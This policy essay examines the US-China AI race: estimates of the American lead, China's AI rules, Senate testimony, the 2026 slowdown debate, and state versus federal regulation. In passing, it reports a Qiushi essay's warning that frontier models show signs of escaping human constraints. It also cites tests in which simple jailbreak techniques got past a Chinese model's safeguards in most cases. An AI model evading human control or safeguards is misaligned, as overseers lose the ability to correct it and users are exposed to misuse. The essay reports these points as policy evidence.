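Graylin puts the American lead in models at two to three months, and Wang at six to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said the lead could be three, six or 18 months, depending "on who you ask".

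Much of the difference between estimates comes from the tests used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the group's own results, and *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones. All the figures below compare open models with closed ones.

| Source | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 |
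| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Another general index, average since January | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably matters most here. Developers can train on published questions, on purpose or by accident, and the larger gap on secret questions suggests that public tests overstate how good open models are. If so, the three-month figure is somewhat low.

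The measured size of the lead also depends on the index used. Willison reports that the Chinese model Kimi ranked second in the world at launch on the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, scoring 55 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58 and Claude Fable 5.1's 53. Raschka used a different index from the same company because the main one changes its tests from version to version. SemiAnalysis deals with this problem by dividing its comparison into eras, beginning with the four benchmarks that mattered in 2023.

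People can also pick the estimate that suits their case. Graylin uses the short lead to argue that export controls aren't working. A company could use the same two or three months to argue that there is no time for a safety test. But if Trump is right that America leads "by a lot", it would probably still lead after a month's delay. Anyone who calls the lead huge when praising American companies and very small when opposing a rule should explain which measure has changed.

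### Why a few months might matter

In most industries, a three-month lead would matter little. It could matter more in AI if AI systems take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In this view, progress speeds up sharply because the supply of human experts no longer limits it, and the leader pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, cyberattacks and defenses that its rival can't match, until it can disarm the rival while losing little itself.

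Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that America is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster. In those three months, American laboratories make as much progress as they would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If Chinese laboratories then speed up just as much, they are still three months behind, but the difference in what the systems can do is far greater. America would still have to use this advantage before its own progress slowed and China caught up. Aschenbrenner would use it to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on the spread of the technology.

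Parrack accepts that AI can speed up research, but he thinks compute is America's real advantage. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He thinks the United States could deliberately slow its frontier research and still match China's pace, so long as it kept its chips and protected its models from theft. Anyone who invokes the dominance doctrine against a rule should therefore say whether the rule would reduce compute, slow research or only delay releases.

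### Objections to the race, and replies

One objection is that capabilities spread too fast for anyone to keep a lead. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reported that Zhipu's open model had similar abilities. Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and software is much easier to copy than fissile material.

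Supporters of the race view can reply that the five-month lead was useful. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but it is a good example of a temporary lead being useful. But it is a poor argument against waiting before release, since Anthropic used its lead to hold the model back.

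Another objection is that a race needs a finish line, and AI has no clear one. "We're not gonna get some big memo once we reach AGI," Edelman told Brookings. Graylin argues that AI is closer to a contest between platforms, which many companies can win and has no end. I'm not sure the finish line matters as much as they suggest.

Countries compete over navies and trade without a finish line, and a country can be worse off for falling behind. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes that kind of case, arguing that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. The lack of a finish line does weaken the claim that America will simply "win".

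A third objection is that China is pursuing something other than AGI. Kyle Chan of Brookings describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He says they want AI in factories, schools, hospitals and drug research, and few of them treat AGI as the overriding goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It warns that an American sprint could provoke China into racing too, which could lead to war or a loss of human control over AI.

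But the evidence on China's goals is mixed. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. Edelman rejects the race framing as too simple, but still thinks racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China", while in America it is more of a justification for policies after the fact. Graylin concedes that Beijing can direct its companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake. Goals can also change faster than a country can build data centers, so a defender of the race view can reasonably prepare for the possibility that China might decide to compete for superintelligence later.

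In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticizes the race story but takes its logic seriously. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he lists the assumptions behind the strong version of the story, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. He calls it "plausible" that AI will reach such a point. One can therefore accept that a lead could someday be decisive and still doubt that the two governments are already racing for it. Someone who uses the race to oppose a rule today needs evidence for both claims.

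### Is China unregulated?

China had been regulating AI services for almost three years when David Sacks complained in January 2025 that Biden had issued an order burdening American companies without asking whether China would do the same. In March 2022, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Rules on synthetic images, audio and video followed in January 2023.

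China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. If a service is open to the Chinese public and could sway opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, providers need the regulator's approval before launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

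The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. They also require developers to respect intellectual property. To test compliance, a technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

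Beijing has loosened some of its rules on AI. The April 2023 draft of its measures on generative AI covered research and development and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, and requires only effective steps to improve accuracy. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing it with regulators. In 2025, the government also left a general AI law out of its annual legislative plan, after including one in 2023 and 2024.

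Graylin calls China's AI industry "one of the most heavily regulated in the world" and says the claim that China won't slow down "is not based on facts". He is right that Chinese companies face government review before a public launch, a requirement American companies have long resisted. Wang adds that the heads of Chinese laboratories also face less formal pressure, because they know the state can go after them as it went after the businesses of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020.

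China's AI rules mostly concern speech and public order, and they didn't stop Zhipu from releasing GLM-5.3 with weak protection against misuse. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The tests were Anthropic's, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so the results deserve some caution. Still, an American executive could fairly say that Chinese developers face no equivalent of a particular safety test, though not that they face no rules. Before saying how much longer American companies are delayed than Chinese ones, she would need to subtract any delay the Chinese rules cause.

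That comparison may soon change. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), reported that China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover research, which the 2023 measures do not.

The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Neither an essay nor a promise to legislate delays any model, but if Beijing writes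 binding standards for research, an American safety rule would reduce the American lead by less than it would today.

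## Safety rules: the argument in testimony and interviews

The usual argument against safety rules at home has three premises: the rules slow American developers, the slowdown lets Chinese developers catch up, and the harm from that is greater than the risk the rules would reduce. The rivalry is a reason against a particular rule only if all three premises hold for that rule. Speakers often give only the conclusion. When Senator Cruz announced his May 2025 hearing on AI, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

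Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as a bet that a country can win first and fix the problems later. In his version, every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. That claim is easy to attack because it leaves no room for a trade-off. A company can object to a rule while believing only the much weaker claim that this rule would harm security more than help it. Refuting the strong claim doesn't refute the weaker one, so the premises need testing against actual rules.

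### How much a rule slows a developer

Abiri calls the first premise the "low drag assumption", a confusing name for the assumption that rules cause a lot of drag. He replies that well-designed rules cause little delay and can save time. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from let it clear outside data for use in 58 percent less time. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products in a supervised "sandbox" and reduced the average time to authorization by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before Congress reformed the process in 1992, and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

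These examples support one kind of regulation over another more than they support regulating at all. The sandbox was 40 percent faster than the regulator's normal procedure, not faster than having no procedure. A review of 9.9 months is quick for a drug, but if the American lead in public models is about three months, an AI model delayed that long would come out well after Chinese developers had matched it. IBM's saving came from its own data program, and no agency had to approve the result.

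Abiri concedes that bad rules slow companies down. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Ninety percent of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines.

Cruz likes to cite Europe as evidence that regulation slows technology companies. He told the hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed the gap mainly to technology and shale gas, and blamed Europe's heavy rules for its weakness in technology. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that digital rules impose costs, especially on small firms, but thinks Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration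 policy and rigid labor markets matter far more. Neither account includes an estimate of how much a given safety test would slow a given laboratory.

### Putting a number on it

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to supply that number in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten. He started from the leading safety bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In his summary, they would make the largest developers publish a safety policy and the rules they set for their models' behavior. Developers would also have to protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help someone hack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons, and tell the government if it could.

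Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, and Alexander guessed they spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it pays higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's next big model to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent in total. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he thought would be the next demands.

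Alexander put America's compute at ten times China's. If training costs rise by 2 percent and budgets stay the same, that advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the drop can be converted into time. The table assumes that each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead.

| Rise in training costs | American compute as a multiple of China's | Time lost from a lead of one to two years |
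|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10 percent | 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| 100 percent | 5 | about 4 to 7 months |

The bottom row shows the worst case that Alexander raises against his own argument, in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Even then, America would keep more than half of its lead.

His inputs are rough, and a lead of one to two years is much longer than the measured gaps between public models. The overestimate doesn't weaken his argument, because if ten times the compute gives only a three-month lead, a 2 percent rise in costs shortens it by less than a day.

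The bigger problem is that he counts mostly money. A rule that makes a developer wait for permission may require almost no extra compute and still delay the developer by months. The 1 percent figure includes some delay, but it can't account for a review with no deadline.

### Rules that would cost far more

The industry's best reply is that Alexander estimated the burden of only the mildest proposed rules. Government approval before release would be far more burdensome, and some of the best evidence for this comes from China. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited roughly six months for regulators to complete a mandatory security assessment. Abiri rightly cites the delay as evidence that Chinese developers face rules too, but it also shows that an approval process can take twice as long as America's whole lead in public models. Abiri notes that most leading Chinese models later got through within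 weeks, once the paperwork was standardized, but an American company applying to a new agency would be in Baidu's position.

Some rules could also slow the adoption of AI without affecting the laboratories. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. In his account, any school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions must assess the system every year, notify the people it affects and let them appeal. He thinks these duties could deter small organizations from using AI at all, and that China hopes to win the race through its applications of the technology. Expressing the cost of regulation as a percentage of training costs would leave out the effect of slower adoption.

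He also concedes that stricter safety rules may come and that China may solve its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. If both happened at once, he says, the threat from China would be a relevant response to safety concerns. A company could therefore oppose a cheap rule today because it expects an expensive one to follow. That position is coherent, but the company would have to argue that the cheap rule makes the expensive one more likely. It couldn't honestly say that the cheap rule itself would lose the race.

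Some safety rules might even widen America's lead over China. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Alexander adds that a modest rule could prevent a small disaster that would otherwise lead to much harsher regulation, as the September 11 attacks did for aviation. He can't show that either effect outweighs the rules' drawbacks, and he claims only that it is too early to know whether safety rules slow America down or speed it up relative to China.

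### Whether the lost time matters

Abiri calls the second premise the "durable lead" assumption. He cites Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on the site fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing power. He attributes this to falling computing costs, openly published models, leaks, and researchers who take what they know to new jobs. If a lead disappears within months, he argues, it makes little sense to accept permanent risks for it.

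A defender of the race view can use the same numbers to argue for haste. Lisa Su of AMD told the May 2025 hearing that America "must continue to run faster" because nobody else in the race stands still. The short lead is weaker evidence than either side suggests, because its value depends on what a country can do in those months. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let America secure critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defense. The head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders is a small example of such a benefit.

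The third premise, that racing makes the country safer on balance, is the hardest to test. The argument for it draws on an old idea in international relations, that a much stronger state can deter its rivals without fighting. But a lead over China doesn't protect Americans from an accident with an American model, and Abiri replies that speed without safeguards creates its own dangers. He expects cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation first, then help for small groups seeking biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

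An American rule binds only American developers. If a freely available Chinese model can help someone make a weapon, testing American models removes only part of the risk. That part is probably large today, because American models tend to acquire dangerous abilities first, and it would shrink if Chinese models caught up. To show that a particular rule does more harm than good, a speaker would have to estimate both how much risk it removes and how much it would reduce the American lead, and nobody at the May 2025 hearing tried to do that.

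### What a study of Senate testimony can show

Leach looked for the ideas behind such testimony in the six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She picked out passages of one to six lines from each statement, grouped them into themes, and took notes on the shared understandings of AI they expressed. Besides "AI nationalism", she found the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits and that its development is inevitable. The idea of inevitability supports the argument about China, since slowing down achieves little if somebody else will build the same thing anyway. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

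Her nationalism theme is wider than the race framing. It includes Senator Chris Coons's worry that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and his wish for American AI to strengthen democracy. It also includes passages that mention no other country, such as a call by Christina Montgomery of IBM for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Montgomery was describing the kind of rule she would accept, which is a position on regulation even if one thinks it too weak. A reader would need to see the question she was asked to know whether she answered it.

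Leach doesn't code whether witnesses answered their questions, so her study can't show how often the race framing accompanied a deflection. One person appears to have done all the coding, so there is no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed. Leach also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in her methods section and appendix, but writes in her findings that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants. The difference matters in a paper about the industry's influence over the hearings, because ten is a clear majority of 16 but just under half of 21.

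Dario Amodei testified at the second of these hearings, in July 2023. According to Abiri, he warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years. He still argued against pausing American development, saying it would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values".

### Exchanges from May 2025

Altman, Su, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave testified on 8 May 2025 at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a lightly edited record of the session published by Tech Policy Press, lets readers compare each reply with its question.

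Cruz asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." He argued that the best models need computing power, algorithms and data, and that America gains influence when the world chooses its products. If rules stopped American companies from making the best products, he said, people would use a better one from someone without those rules.

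Altman's reply passes the fourth question because he said what he thought of prior approval. It was Cruz who brought up the race, in his question. On the first question, Altman named a lead of sorts, the worldwide popularity of American products, but gave no measure of it. The mechanism he described only partly fits the rule, because he talked about limits on training data and chip supply, while prior approval mainly delays the release of a finished model. He called the effect "disastrous" but gave no amount. He also didn't mention that Chinese companies need approval before a public launch.

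According to Lima-Strong's summary, Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. The blogger thezvi quoted that summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether the plan was for developers not to vet their systems. The transcript doesn't support that reading, because Cruz had asked about government approval, which Altman could oppose while still testing his own models.

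Altman gave a better argument when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what specifically had gone wrong in Europe. He replied that OpenAI often launches a feature or model that is "not available in the EU" because of the long process required before release there, which leaves Europeans "some number of months behind". His answer gives a specific cause and a rough length for the delay. However, the delay he describes is in Europeans' access to models, and it doesn't stop OpenAI from building its next one.

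The example would have strengthened his reply to Cruz. Moments after hearing it, Schmitt estimated that China was two to six months behind on language models. An American approval process that also took "some number of months" could use up that lead in public models. This is the strongest case against prior approval from the hearing, but no witness connected the approval delay to the size of the lead. Altman had said only that America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time".

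Senator Brian Schatz spoke after Cruz and said he knew of nobody on the committee who wanted European-style approval. He asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good," and added that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. He didn't mention China, so the first three questions don't apply. He also didn't say which policy he had in mind, and Schatz moved on to labels for AI-generated content.

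Senator John Hickenlooper asked whether voluntary evaluations by qualified, independent evaluators could help validate a company's own tests. Altman said that such testing was already part of OpenAI's process, that it found things the company had missed, and that external testers were "critical". He answered directly, again without mentioning China. But the question was an easy one, because voluntary tests place no obligation on companies. Nobody asked Altman whether Congress should require outside testing, which might have prompted him to bring up the rivalry with China.

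A moment earlier, Hickenlooper had asked Smith which independent teams, other than Microsoft's own product developers, reviewed the company's Copilot assistant before release. Smith gave a partial answer that didn't mention China. He described OpenAI's internal process, a safety board it shared with Microsoft, a second board at Microsoft, and teams that attack the product to find its flaws, but he didn't name a reviewer from outside the two companies.

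The clearest deflection on safety didn't involve China either. Senator Amy Klobuchar cited a report that AI models were making more false statements, and asked what "standards or metrics" OpenAI used to check its training data and its models' output for correctness. Altman didn't name any, and said instead that the problem was getting much better, that ChatGPT cites its sources, and that users are smart enough to know when to rely on it.

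These exchanges suggest that searching a transcript for "China" would miss some of the worst replies. They also show that the questioner, rather than the witness, can introduce the race. Cruz asked how a rule would affect America's chances of winning, and a witness who answers that question has no reason to say what the rule would do for safety.

The witnesses saw some standards as useful. When Senator Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Intrator said standards give companies a common vocabulary, which lets them move faster. This is a substantive use of the race framing to support government standards, though he didn't estimate how much faster companies would move.

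### The slowdown debate of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, so that safety research could catch up. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

Amodei still warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to America and the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. If a Chinese lead is so dangerous, America can slow down only while it stays ahead, so China's progress limits how long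 the slowdown can last.

Amodei should face the same four questions as anyone else. "A Chinese lead in AI" is as vague as "leadership in AI", but his demand about chips points to a lead in computing power, which can be measured. The mechanism is also reasonable, since fewer chips would slow Chinese research and give American laboratories more room to wait. How much more is uncertain. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory may do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, which would let it cut its pace by almost half and still keep up, but a smaller advantage would leave less room to slow down.

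Altman's support is surprising given his testimony of May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The lead in public models doesn't explain the change, since it seems to have stayed about the same. Schmitt had put it at two to six months, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months between open and closed models. Altman may have come to see the danger as greater, or he may have found a voluntary joint slowdown more acceptable than a law. Either way, he didn't treat the race with China as a decisive reason against slowing down.

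On 13 September, while visiting Ireland, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI. He said that the United States had to keep its lead over China, and that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen". He told reporters at his Doonbeg resort that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, reports that he also said guardrails could be added.

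Trump's reply passes the fourth question, because he was asked whether America should slow down and he answered no. It does badly on the others. He didn't name a lead when he said "Whoever wins with AI wins." He had little need to explain how a slowdown would slow developers, since that is its purpose, but he would still have to say why a coordinated one would help China, and by how much. He could have given one figure even in brief remarks to reporters.

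His remarks on safety are in tension. He answered the question of whether the dangers are real by calling them "things that won't happen", but gave no reason. He also said that guardrails can be added, which concedes that some rules are compatible with staying ahead. If so, the need to stay ahead isn't an objection to tighter rules in general. It matters more which guardrails he would accept and when, and he didn't say.

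The best support for his position was how other governments responded. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days, Chinese state media had called the proposal an American containment strategy and European governments had said that halting AI wasn't an option. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts expected no agreement when the two presidents met the following week. If America slows down and China doesn't, all the time America loses is time lost relative to China.

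Withholding chips from China, as Amodei proposes, makes it safer for America to slow down alone, because Chinese developers would find it harder to catch up. But it also gives Beijing a reason to see the plan as an attempt to hold China back, which makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Which effect matters more depends partly on how likely China was to agree in the first place.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Evidence could support the claim that the risk is overblown, but calling the concerns self-serving doesn't help anyone decide whether they are justified. Anthropic might well profit from limits on its Chinese competitors, and OpenAI might profit from avoiding an approval process, but either company's argument could still be right.

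## State AI laws and the demand for one federal rule

Congress had no general AI safety law in May 2025, when Cruz's witnesses warned it against passing a burdensome one. Most of the new rules came from the states, and companies made a separate argument against those, saying that fifty different state laws would overwhelm American developers with paperwork that Chinese developers would ignore. They usually proposed preemption, in which one federal rule would replace the "patchwork" of state laws.

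The argument for one federal rule combines the claim that fifty different state rules cost more than one with the claim that the one rule should be light. A person can accept either claim without the other. The rivalry with China supports the first only if differing state rules would slow American AI companies relative to Chinese ones, and the second only if a stricter federal rule would.

### What three companies told the White House

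OpenAI drew the most direct link to China. Its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages (OpenAI, 2025). The phrase usually describes companies moving to wherever the rules are lightest. OpenAI used it to mean that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so the laws would mainly burden American companies. It asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already proposed that year, and named California's SB 1047 as an example of what to preempt. It suggested replacing state rules with a "purely voluntary" partnership in which the government would test models and share intelligence about threats.

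OpenAI was answering the government's question, and unlike most speakers, it named a way state laws could reduce the American lead, which was uneven enforcement. But it described the lead only as "not wide" and narrowing, and didn't estimate how much the state laws would reduce it. The number of bills isn't a good measure of that effect either, because a bill binds nobody until it becomes law.

A bigger problem with the mechanism is that it applies to federal law too, since Washington would also find it easier to fine OpenAI than DeepSeek. If uneven enforcement helps China, a binding federal rule would help China as well, and only a voluntary one would avoid the problem. OpenAI's argument for preemption is therefore really an argument for a light rule. Another remedy would be to enforce the rules against Chinese models sold in America. OpenAI evidently thinks governments can keep some Chinese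 models out, since it suggests elsewhere in the submission that those that violate users' privacy could be banned from data centers in allied countries.

In its submission, Google (2025) also asks for preemption of state laws on frontier models. It warns that a "fragmented regulatory environment" would slow development, and calls the matter "properly a federal prerogative". The passage doesn't mention China. A developer normally releases the same model in every state, so one large state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, which is a reason to want Congress to decide regardless of how Chinese laboratories are doing. Google doesn't say how strict the federal framework should be, only that it should protect national security and let innovation thrive.

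Anthropic (2025) didn't ask for preemption. It tied the American lead to tighter export controls, better protection of laboratories against theft, and a government able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged. After the administration published its plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* called export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership".

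It is clear how Anthropic's proposals to prevent model theft would help maintain a lead over China, because a rival who steals a model doesn't have to pay to train it. It is much less clear how its transparency proposals, such as publishing a safety policy, would lengthen that lead. Anthropic's submission didn't estimate how many months any of its proposals would add.

### Fifty rules or one strict rule

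A hypothetical example shows how one of the two claims can be true without the other. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 days of staff time to comply with one state's strict safety rule. The other 49 states then pass the same rule with small differences, and each version adds 20 days for extra forms and legal advice.

Complying with the fifty strict rules takes 1,000 + (49 × 20) = 1,980 days. One equally strict federal rule takes 1,000 days, and a light one takes 100. Replacing the fifty strict rules with the light federal rule saves 1,880 days, of which 980 come from having a single rule and 900 from making it lighter. Complaints about a patchwork don't justify the 900. Fifty light rules would take 1,080 days, about as much work as one strict rule.

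A company can often satisfy all the states by meeting the strictest rule and filing some extra paperwork. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California's SB 53 normally gives them 15 days. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is much stronger when one state requires what another forbids, because a company then can't comply with both.

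The 1,980 days in the example are about a year's work for nine people. A laboratory with thousands of employees could easily absorb that, but it could put a startup with ten out of business. That is a good reason to exempt small companies or to have one rule. The burden on startups matters more for how quickly American businesses adopt AI than for the lead in frontier models, which few startups train.

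Neither OpenAI's nor Google's passage on state law gives a measured cost or delay. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece from Bloomberg Government, calls preemption a debate about national security and mentions a $227 million AI governance industry. Even if all of that money went to complying with state laws, it would be less than 1 percent of $25 billion, the low end of what Scott Alexander expected OpenAI's next big model to cost. But the figure is a poor measure of compliance costs, since it includes work unrelated to state law and presumably excludes what companies spend on their own staff.

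Alexander's estimate that safety bills might add 1 or 2 percent to training costs doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only the cost of what the bills require. The case for a single rule depends on the extra cost of the differences between the bills, which corresponds to the 20 days per state in the example.

### From SB 1047 to the moratorium

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they failed. Opponents were already invoking China when the state legislature passed the bill in August 2024. In the Taipei Times, columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes an open letter in which AI entrepreneurs and researchers predicted "catastrophic" effects on innovation and warned that "places like China" would pull ahead. The prediction might have been right, but the quoted words give no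 mechanism beyond harm to innovation and no estimate of the effect's size.

Thorbecke replies that China had been advancing rapidly despite heavy oversight of its own. China's example shows that a country can regulate AI and still make progress, though not how much faster it would have moved without the rules. She also notes that OpenAI opposed the bill on the ground that such legislation should be left to Congress, which leaves open what a federal rule should say. About six months later, OpenAI told the White House that it wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

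Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Cruz's hearing, the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The moratorium would have created a uniform rule by barring every state from regulating AI, but it put no federal duties in place of state laws. Someone who wanted one safety standard instead of fifty had reason to support it only if they trusted Congress to write that standard later.

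Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz, but she abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children, among others. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The new law mostly requires developers to disclose information and leaves out SB 1047's broad liability.

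### An order, a framework and stricter bills

President Trump turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025, that described the United States as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

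The order could pressure states, but it couldn't repeal their laws. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act within days of the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported the following June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning not to.

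In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. The framework would also shield developers from some lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) quotes a White House statement that a patchwork of state laws would hurt innovation and the country's "ability to lead in the global AI race".

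The White House statement supports a single rule, but it doesn't explain why the government shouldn't create a new body to write that rule or why developers need protection from lawsuits. A federal agency could apply one demanding standard in all fifty states. To use China as a reason for the lighter parts of the framework, the administration would have to show that a new agency or more lawsuits would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones, who already have a regulator.

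Two members of Congress soon proposed combining preemption with heavier duties for AI companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group still thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

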